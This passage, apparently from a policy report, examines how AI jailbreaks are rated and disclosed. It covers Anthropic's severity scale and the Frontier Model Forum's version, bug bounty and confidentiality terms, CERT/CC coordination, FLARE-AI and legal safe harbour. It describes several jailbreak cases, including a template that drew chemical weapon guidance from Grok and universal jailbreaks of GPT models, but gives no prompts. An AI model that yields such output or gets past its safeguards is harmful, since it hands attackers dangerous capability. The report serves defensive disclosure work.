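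The episode gives companies a reason to be wary of outside testers. If a modest finding can get a product taken offline, a developer may restrict who tests it or dispute every report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers already contest the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, even when the tester is as well connected as FAR.AI. Researchers may also hesitate to report what they find, because even a careful private report could do more damage than they intended.

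Since the suspension, Anthropic has promised to notify the government when it learns of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them. Someone who privately reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should now expect the government to hear about it. This is an improvement on what happened in June, because the government would get Anthropic's assessment along with the news, but Anthropic decides what is significant.

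### The missing measure of severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the finding was. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new. This argument assumes that every model has such jailbreaks, which has some theoretical support. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they do, so a government that accepts it still needs a way to tell trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

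Ways to score jailbreaks already existed. In March 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) described a score from 0 to 10 that Mozilla's 0DIN team uses to sort reported jailbreaks. The score is based on how much prohibited content a model produces on subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical weapons and copyrighted text. A high score means the model revealed a lot that it should have withheld, but an attacker might have found all of it in a library. The dispute in June was about what an attacker would gain, which the score doesn't measure.

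### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic means each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Level 4 includes, for example, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. Anthropic promises to start work on a first defence as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is at this level.

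A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

*Capability gain* measures how much the model's output improves on existing tools. It gets the top score of 4 when the output matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if the model mixes good answers with many false ones, because the attacker then needs an expert's judgement to pick out the good ones.

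*Breadth*, the range of tasks, is zero for a technique that works on only a single vulnerability.

*Ease of weaponisation* assumes that the attacker already has the technique. The relevant skill is working with language models rather than hacking. A jailbreak that takes a specialist days of careful prompting can still produce output that would impress a professional hacker, so it can score low on ease of weaponisation and high on capability gain.

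*Discoverability*, the ease of obtaining the technique, is the axis that publication changes.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0, whatever its other scores. Without this rule, a well-known trick that got a model to repeat a beginner's tutorial could score points for being broad, easy and public, and so look dangerous. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is at level 4, while an example of a database attack taken from common tutorials is at level 0.

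Anthropic allows a scorer to raise the final level above the one set by the total, but never to lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. The rule prevents a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then finding reasons to reduce it, but the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes to begin with.

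### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, to show how the result of this rule changes with the baseline. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have provided a large capability gain. The same answer today provides none, so the scorer stops at level 0.

The 2021 case also shows why Anthropic needed the floor rule. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, and its total might look moderate, yet an attacker with that one answer could have broken into systems all over the world. The draft explicitly allows a scorer to raise the level for a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable.

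By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would be at level 0, regardless of its other features, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct and covers everything the technique could do. A shared scale would therefore not have ended the dispute in June, but it would have narrowed it to whether the technique got anything out of Fable 5 that other models could not provide, which testers could investigate.

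If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, the baseline moves to include everything that model can do, and the apparent severity of jailbreaks that unlock the same things in better-protected models drops towards zero. This is correct as an estimate of marginal risk because, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* points out, an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. But it also lets the least careful company make everyone else's failures look less severe. Shevlane and Dafoe saw the same problem in publishing, where each researcher can excuse a release by pointing to the others.

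### How publication changes the score

Publishing a jailbreak that was reported in confidence can raise its discoverability score from zero to the maximum. The table shows the effect on the total, using invented scores and assuming that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, reported in confidence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
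| The same jailbreak, posted publicly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| No gain over existing tools, posted publicly | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Level 0 |

Posting the powerful jailbreak adds four points to its score, even though the prompt and the model's answers stay the same. That could raise the jailbreak from high to critical, depending on where the boundaries between levels fall. Posting the jailbreak in the last row doesn't change its score.

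This is a sensible way to describe risk, but it could encourage finders to publish jailbreaks if developers also use the score to decide what to fix first. A jailbreak reported in confidence would score lower than one posted on X, so it may take longer to be fixed. Developers can avoid this by giving confidential reports a fixed deadline, whatever their score.

The draft also doesn't make clear whether confidentiality alone is enough for a score of zero. Even if a trusted reporter keeps a simple technique secret, someone else will probably find it. Some people may already be using it privately, like the Discord users who asked each other to keep their prompts off public sites. For simple techniques, the scorer should consider how hard the technique is to find and give little weight to promises of confidentiality.

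### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft and suggests that Anthropic was involved, though it could not confirm this. Anthropic had said in June that it wanted a consensus standard, so a framework from an industry body would be the natural next step.

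The four axes remain, three of them under new names, and each is now scored from 0 to 3. The first two make up a severity score, and the last two make up a likelihood score.

| | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | The Forum's version 1.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Top score for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts | Top score if the jailbroken model attacks about as well as one with no safeguards |
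| Breadth, now "capability scope" | Zero if it works on one vulnerability | Zero if it works for one action or target; top score if it works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation, now "ease of deployment" | Higher if the attacker needs less effort and less skill with language models | Zero if an expert has to steer the model; top score if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
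| Discoverability, now "ease of discovery" | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; full score if public | Zero if finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure; top score if anyone can look it up |
| Final rating | Sum of the four scores, which a scorer may raise but not lower | Severity and likelihood added together, with capability gain as both floor and ceiling |

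The ceiling corrects a weakness in the draft. Under the scoring assumed in the earlier table, a jailbreak with a capability gain of only 1 and full marks on the other three axes would total 13, the same as the powerful jailbreak that someone posted publicly. If capability gain limits the final rating, a jailbreak that barely helps an attacker can no longer get the top rating just because it is easy to use and widely known.

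The new top score for capability gain may be harder to apply, because the scorer has to know what the model could do with no safeguards. For Fable 5, the closest comparison is Mythos 5, which most outsiders can't use. An independent researcher could show that a jailbreak works but would have to rely on Anthropic, or one of the few organisations with access to Mythos 5, to say how closely the jailbroken model matches it.

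According to Tom's Hardware, the score of zero for ease of discovery reflects how much effort an attacker would need to find the jailbreak, regardless of whether the person who reported it kept it private. If the Forum has really dropped confidentiality as a reason for a low score, a jailbreak that anyone could stumble on would stay urgent even if its finder reported it privately. Publishing a hard-to-find jailbreak would still raise its score.

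The Forum also presents a score of zero more cautiously than Anthropic, which calls such a finding informational. The Forum stresses that the finding may still be harmful and that companies should deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. Both measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028.

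The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 of the framework yet. It plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The Forum's members include the companies most likely to use the framework, but membership does not commit them to publishing scores or fixing anything by a given date.

### What critics say

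Resilient Cyber wrote about Anthropic's original proposal, before the Forum's version appeared, but its main objections apply to both. They draw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave companies a common language, but many misused the scores to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also notes that the American cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a method that gives more weight to circumstances.

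The score for a software flaw does not reflect whether attackers are exploiting it or whether the affected machine matters, and jailbreak scores have the same gap. A jailbreak would get the same score whether it worked on a customer service chatbot or on an agent that can change a company's live systems, though the jailbroken agent could do far more damage. This is a serious objection for businesses that build on a model. It matters less to the developer, who has to decide whether to repair the model for everyone at once, and it would not have mattered much in June, when the government was concerned about what Fable 5 could do for any attacker.

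The likelihood scores are also only informed guesses. Nobody can yet check whether the jailbreaks that score high for ease of discovery are the ones attackers use, because jailbreak attacks have no public records like those kept for attacks on software flaws.

Resilient Cyber's last objection is that the companies are writing the scale by which others will judge them. Techzine similarly sees the proposal as a bid by Anthropic to write the rules for its industry. Resilient Cyber would prefer to merge the work into an existing effort such as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System of OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. Resilient Cyber's author, a founding member of that project, admits to being biased. The project's other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

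Who applies the scale probably matters more than who owns it. A developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in finding no capability gain, and under either version of the scale that finding alone can keep the rating at the bottom. CAISI would be a more credible scorer. It has already tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic has promised government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, so the testers could themselves compare a jailbroken model with existing tools.

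## Reporting channels, bug bounties and embargoes

A developer cannot rate or fix a jailbreak that it doesn't know about, and Rich Barton-Cooper found that reporting one could be harder than discovering it. On 9 September 2025, while building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly act against their users' wishes, he noticed that a prompt he had written to produce training data might also work as a jailbreak. After two or three hours of changes it worked reliably on one model, and about three days later he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He had been planning to publish the code that contained the original prompt.

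### A report to xAI

In October he reported the jailbreak to xAI (now called SpaceXAI), the developer of Grok. The company's bug bounty programme excludes problems with the model and directs people to an email address for safety reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he sent that address screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

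He tried to reach the other affected developers both formally and informally, as some had no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. In his and Gleave's experience, a report often reached the right team only after they contacted someone they knew there. Some developers fixed the problem, while others released new models that were still vulnerable.

xAI may have acted on Barton-Cooper's report despite its silence. Grok 4 had been among the most reliably jailbroken models in autumn 2025, but when he tested it again later, it fully answered only 20 of 179 harmful requests. The newer Grok 4.5 answered one. The company may instead have improved its safeguards for other reasons. This uncertainty is a practical problem for a researcher trying to observe an embargo, who can find out whether the prompt still works only by attacking the model again.

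More than ten months after the discovery, he published a success rate for each of the 23 models he tested. He withheld the template, how its parts fitted together, and the names of the parts that mattered most. He also removed quantities and procedures from the model answers he quoted. AI safety institutes and affected developers can request a fuller version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

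Barton-Cooper worried that publishing the success rates would direct attackers to the weakest models, but decided that public awareness justified it. The risk is greatest for the open-weight models on his list, several of which answered nearly every request. He also complained that an independent researcher should not have to make such decisions alone.

### What five developers accept

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the reporting terms of five developers. They are campaigning for different terms, so they have a reason to emphasise the faults, but they quote some of the wording directly.

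| Developer | Jailbreaks accepted | Who may report | Payment | Publishing the finding | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Bounty | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic, confidential programme | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Bounty | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
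| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the finder has coordinated the timing with Anthropic | Allowed |
| Google | None; users can flag answers inside the product | No jailbreak programme | None | No programme terms | No programme terms |
| Meta | None | No jailbreak programme | None | No programme terms | No programme terms |
| xAI | None in its bounty programme; an email address for safety reports | No jailbreak programme | None | No programme terms | No programme terms |

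The boundaries can confuse even experts. Longpre and colleagues found that Google recognises four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, and directs complaints about harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI has several reporting routes that can cover the same problem. Many AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

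In the same survey, nine of the 12 reporting systems allowed public disclosure, including systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The survey covered the companies' general vulnerability programmes, which have different rules from the jailbreak bounties, and this explains the apparent contradiction with Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A researcher may therefore be freer to publish a flaw in a company's website than a jailbreak of its model.

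Only three of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's, accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's and Google's did not. Anonymity matters more for jailbreaks than for many software flaws because the person reporting has usually broken the service's terms to find the problem.

### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic's rules for reporting and publishing jailbreaks differ sharply depending on what the jailbreak helps with. Someone who finds a way to get help with a biological weapon must be admitted to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement before reporting it there. If the jailbreak gets Fable 5 to help with hacking, the finder can report it immediately, warn other companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

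Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the contrast better than the severity of the risks. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government's action against Fable 5, when it urgently needed to show it could handle such reports. The timing supports this explanation, but it is also reasonable to treat biology more cautiously. Companies can patch software after someone publishes an attack, but nobody can quickly protect people against a new pathogen. A report of a biological jailbreak may also contain dangerous instructions, so Anthropic has good reason to control who handles it.

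That argument justifies keeping the prompt and the model's answers secret. It does not justify requiring a researcher to get permission to disclose, years later, that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it, or leaving an expert outside the programme with no clear way to report a biological jailbreak.

One weakness of the cyber programme is that it pays nothing. Anthropic itself once warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious person who found a jailbreak might sell it on the black market. Recognition and the freedom to publish will be enough for some researchers, but probably not for someone who has spent weeks on an attack that criminals would buy.

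### What confidentiality agreements protect

A confidentiality agreement gives a developer time to fix a jailbreak before the prompt is published. Without one, a tester could collect a bounty and post the prompt while it still worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge this risk, so they do not want to abolish the agreements.

Developers could reasonably argue for a longer embargo than is usual for software flaws, because a jailbreak prompt marked as resolved may still work once someone rewords it or tries it on another model.

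The current agreements restrict much more than the prompt, though. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's covers jailbreaks "even resolved ones". These terms can prevent a tester from publishing how long a company took to respond, which would help customers judge the company and be of almost no use to an attacker.

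The restriction on telling other developers is harder to defend. Suppose a jailbreak works on models from two companies. The finder reports it to the first company, which fixes it in 20 days but does not consent to further disclosure. Secrecy then protects only the first company's customers, because the second company's model stays exposed until someone else finds the jailbreak or the first company passes on the warning.

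Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose explicit exceptions for reports to governments and other affected developers, and they also want general descriptions to be allowed. These changes would preserve most of the security benefit of the present agreements. Companies would lose some control over their reputations, which may be why they have not offered these terms.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, similarly objected that a biological bounty for GPT-5.5 required participants to stay silent, gave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and left people outside the programme with nowhere to report. One wrote that the work suited their interests but that the agreement was a lot to ask. These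 comments are weak evidence about how many skilled testers stay away, because people who are content with an agreement rarely go online to praise it.

Bounty programmes also tend to be narrow. Some run for a month or two and cover a particular kind of attack or a single product. A finder whose jailbreak falls outside the dates or scope is in the same position as someone who never applied.

Companies may also have a legal reason to discourage reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. They don't show that any developer ignored a jailbreak report for this reason. But a company that left a detailed warning unanswered could also look worse in court than one that investigated it. OpenAI has shown an interest in limiting such liability. In April 2026 it testified for SB 3444, a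 bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, but it withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill throughout.

### Google's objection

Google excludes jailbreaks because it expects repairs to take long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough. Barton-Cooper's own results give some support to both views. His template worked on every request he put to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on none he put to three newer Claude models, so a developer can stop this kind of attack. However, Anthropic had changed both its models and its external safeguards in the meantime, which looks more like the long-term work Google expects than a quick repair. The later results for Grok 4 are better evidence that a company can strengthen a model already in use.

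Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, that is a reason to lengthen the embargo rather than refuse the report. A company planning months of work on its safeguards needs examples of what currently gets through.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the routes Google offers instead. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. A separate form lets people explain why an answer is illegal in their country, but Google does not guarantee that it will act on a submission. Both routes collect complaints about individual answers and have no place to explain that the same template can produce hundreds of them.

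### CERT/CC and the 45-day rule

CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards a report to the affected companies as soon as practical and normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. It tells companies its plans beforehand and negotiates a different date when necessary. It credits the finder unless the finder prefers otherwise, and it publishes a company's statement even when the company disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment.

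Before publication, CERT/CC may share a report of a flaw with anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including companies whose products turn out to be unaffected. It may also warn operators of critical infrastructure. After publication, the flaw normally gets an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, according to CERT/CC's guide to coordination.

CERT/CC's 45-day deadline is a compromise. CERT/CC considers it demanding for a large organisation and thinks a shorter period would not help. But it also believes that finders who lack a responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish on their own to force a company to act. When CERT/CC sets the deadline, finders don't have to make threats to get a response.

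CERT/CC has already used this process for jailbreaks. In late 2024 Dave Kuszmar found a ChatGPT jailbreak, and according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, which hosts its bounty programme. The FBI and other American agencies showed no interest. He tried OpenAI again with help from the news site BleepingComputer, but without success. He then went to CERT/CC, which reached OpenAI.

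CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) was published on 30 January 2025, 45 days after CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. By then OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak, and a spokesperson thanked the finder, Kuszmar, for disclosing it. Kuszmar had failed to get this response on his own, so the coordinator made a difference.

A second case involved more companies and went less smoothly. Kuszmar and another finder, Jacob Liddle, reported two jailbreaks that together affected eight AI services. CERT/CC notified seven companies before publishing *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) on 25 April 2025, and the report lists the notification dates.

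| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | No |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | No |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | No |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No |
| X | 8 April | 17 | No |

Microsoft's Copilot is also among the affected services, but the note gives no notification date for Microsoft. CERT/CC reports that various companies provided statements and changed their services, but it lists a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell which of the other companies fixed the problem. The embargo was also much shorter for X than for the rest, a common problem when all vendors share one publication date.

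These cases show that a software coordinator can handle jailbreaks, at least modest ones. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks in the second note as low in severity on their own. Its usual rules may not suit a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The policy allows earlier or later publication in unusual cases, but CERT/CC expects to publish especially serious threats sooner. An early warning about a software flaw lets users disconnect a machine or add their own protection, but the potential victims of a jailbreak can do almost nothing with a warning, and attackers can start looking for the method. In such a case, CERT/CC would need to announce early that the problem exists and withhold the method for much longer.

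### One form for many developers

FLARE-AI, a reporting system designed by Longpre and colleagues, is meant to spare people who find flaws from having to notify every organisation themselves. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more on forms. They released FLARE-AI as a public demonstration on 1 July 2026.

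The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise it shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are required, and a finder can fill in up to 30.

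The system then turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the affected models, such as developers, government agencies and AI incident databases. The finder can choose who receives the report or just download it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of unfixed jailbreaks.

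Researchers can send reports to CERT/CC. Its specialists will review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This could correct one of the main failures in Barton-Cooper's case, in which he had to contact each developer separately.

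So far the benefit is mostly potential. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and for the rest the system produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. Developers don't have to respond to the reports they receive. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs, though they tested early versions with security researchers, who filed reports about real flaws they had already found.

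Sending a jailbreak to many recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three recipients and 18% with 20. This suggests that a finder should send the working prompt only to the developers who need it and a general description to everyone else. A researcher bound by OpenAI's or Anthropic's confidentiality agreement might not be free to send either the prompt or the description.

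Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearing house. It would check who submitters are, grade their jailbreaks by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and report how long each company took to fix its models. FLARE-AI routes reports, but it doesn't pay finders or publish repair times. The clearing house would need the developers' money and cooperation, and some developers currently decline jailbreak reports.

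### Sharing between companies

Developers can also warn one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gives jailbreaks as an example of what they may share. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as testing their models or improving their safeguards.

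Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but companies would not do this in public. The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and that this has helped them improve their systems. The update gives no numbers and does not name any models or describe specific fixes. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had found it unclear how the companies were using the agreement.

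This secrecy is partly sensible, since a detailed account could reveal which attacks still work. But the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish how many jailbreaks its members exchanged and how many they fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures of this kind. A finder who reports a jailbreak to one member cannot know whether the others will hear about it, and so still has to contact them all.

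The arrangement also leaves out the developers that most need warning. xAI and the companies behind many open-weight models are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments. It fears that companies will withhold information if volunteering it can trigger a legal duty to report or if it can be used to punish them. The concern is realistic after the suspension of Fable 5, but it also gives companies a convenient argument against supervision.

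### How the UK institute's findings reach the public

The UK AI Security Institute has an advantage over Barton-Cooper because developers let it test models before release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-vetted partners on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public on 9 July. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the system card, OpenAI's account of the model's abilities and risks, appeared with the public release and disclosed that the institute had found universal jailbreaks, which took it only hours.

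Customers and officials therefore learned of the weakness on the day the model became widely available. The institute had broken GPT-5.5 within hours in April, and security had not improved so much that the same team needed weeks to break the newer model.

The disclosure leaves open whether the jailbreak that testers found in June still worked in July, which readers also need to know. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. OpenAI may have repaired the weakness, or FAR.AI's fixed combinations of techniques may just have been less effective than the institute's experts.

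Publishing through a system card also gives the developer considerable control. OpenAI writes the document and decides when to release the model, so the embargo ends on a date that suits its product plans. The institute could publish its own short statement for every model, saying how long its testers needed and whether they had confirmed a fix, without releasing any prompts. Readers could then compare companies and would not have to rely on each company's wording.

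### Legal protection for testers

Anyone who deliberately tries to get harmful answers from a model is probably breaking the developer's usage policy, even if they intend to report the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the usual protections for security researchers may not clearly apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer those protections. The exclusion can therefore leave testers without clear protection as well as without a bounty.

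In 2024 Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Researchers need both protections, because even a company that is unlikely to sue a doctoral student over a chatbot can close the student's account in seconds and end the research.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, announced a broader proposal from 34 authors, including specialists in law and security. It asks developers to protect outside researchers and provide reporting channels, and calls for a way to coordinate reports of flaws that affect several companies. It also includes a standard report form and legal wording that developers can adopt to protect testers. FLARE-AI grew out of this work, so the proposal's reporting measures have advanced further than its legal protections.

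Anthropic's cyber programme meets some of the researchers' demands, since anyone can submit a report and finders can publish and warn others. But it covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. On 15 July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance, including safe harbour language, on running disclosure programmes, according to a later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Companies can ignore the guidance, or follow it for ordinary software flaws and still exclude jailbreaks.

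Lawmakers have paid more attention to companies' reporting duties than to the people who report problems to companies. Longpre and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but still describe protection for good-faith researchers as essential. A company's duty to report an incident to a regulator does not protect an outsider who warned the company beforehand.

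Under a safe harbour, a criminal caught extracting weapon instructions could claim to be a researcher. Developers can reduce this risk by protecting only people who report promptly, collect no more harmful material than they need, and keep working prompts private during an agreed embargo. The forum post *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public* suggests light registration for people who want to test models in ways the usual terms forbid. Registration would help a company distinguish a tester from an attacker, though it would deter some of the people who now work under pseudonyms.

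The same post makes the less common request that testers be able to prove a model is unsafe without revealing their method to its developer. The author fears that a company will block each reported example and then claim to have solved the underlying problem. An independent organisation could confirm the tester's result and publish a censored version. This would fairly test the company's claims, but it would leave the jailbreak unfixed for as long as the tester kept the method secret. That risk is too great for a dangerous universal jailbreak, and a safe harbour could reasonably exclude testers who refuse to tell the developer how it works.
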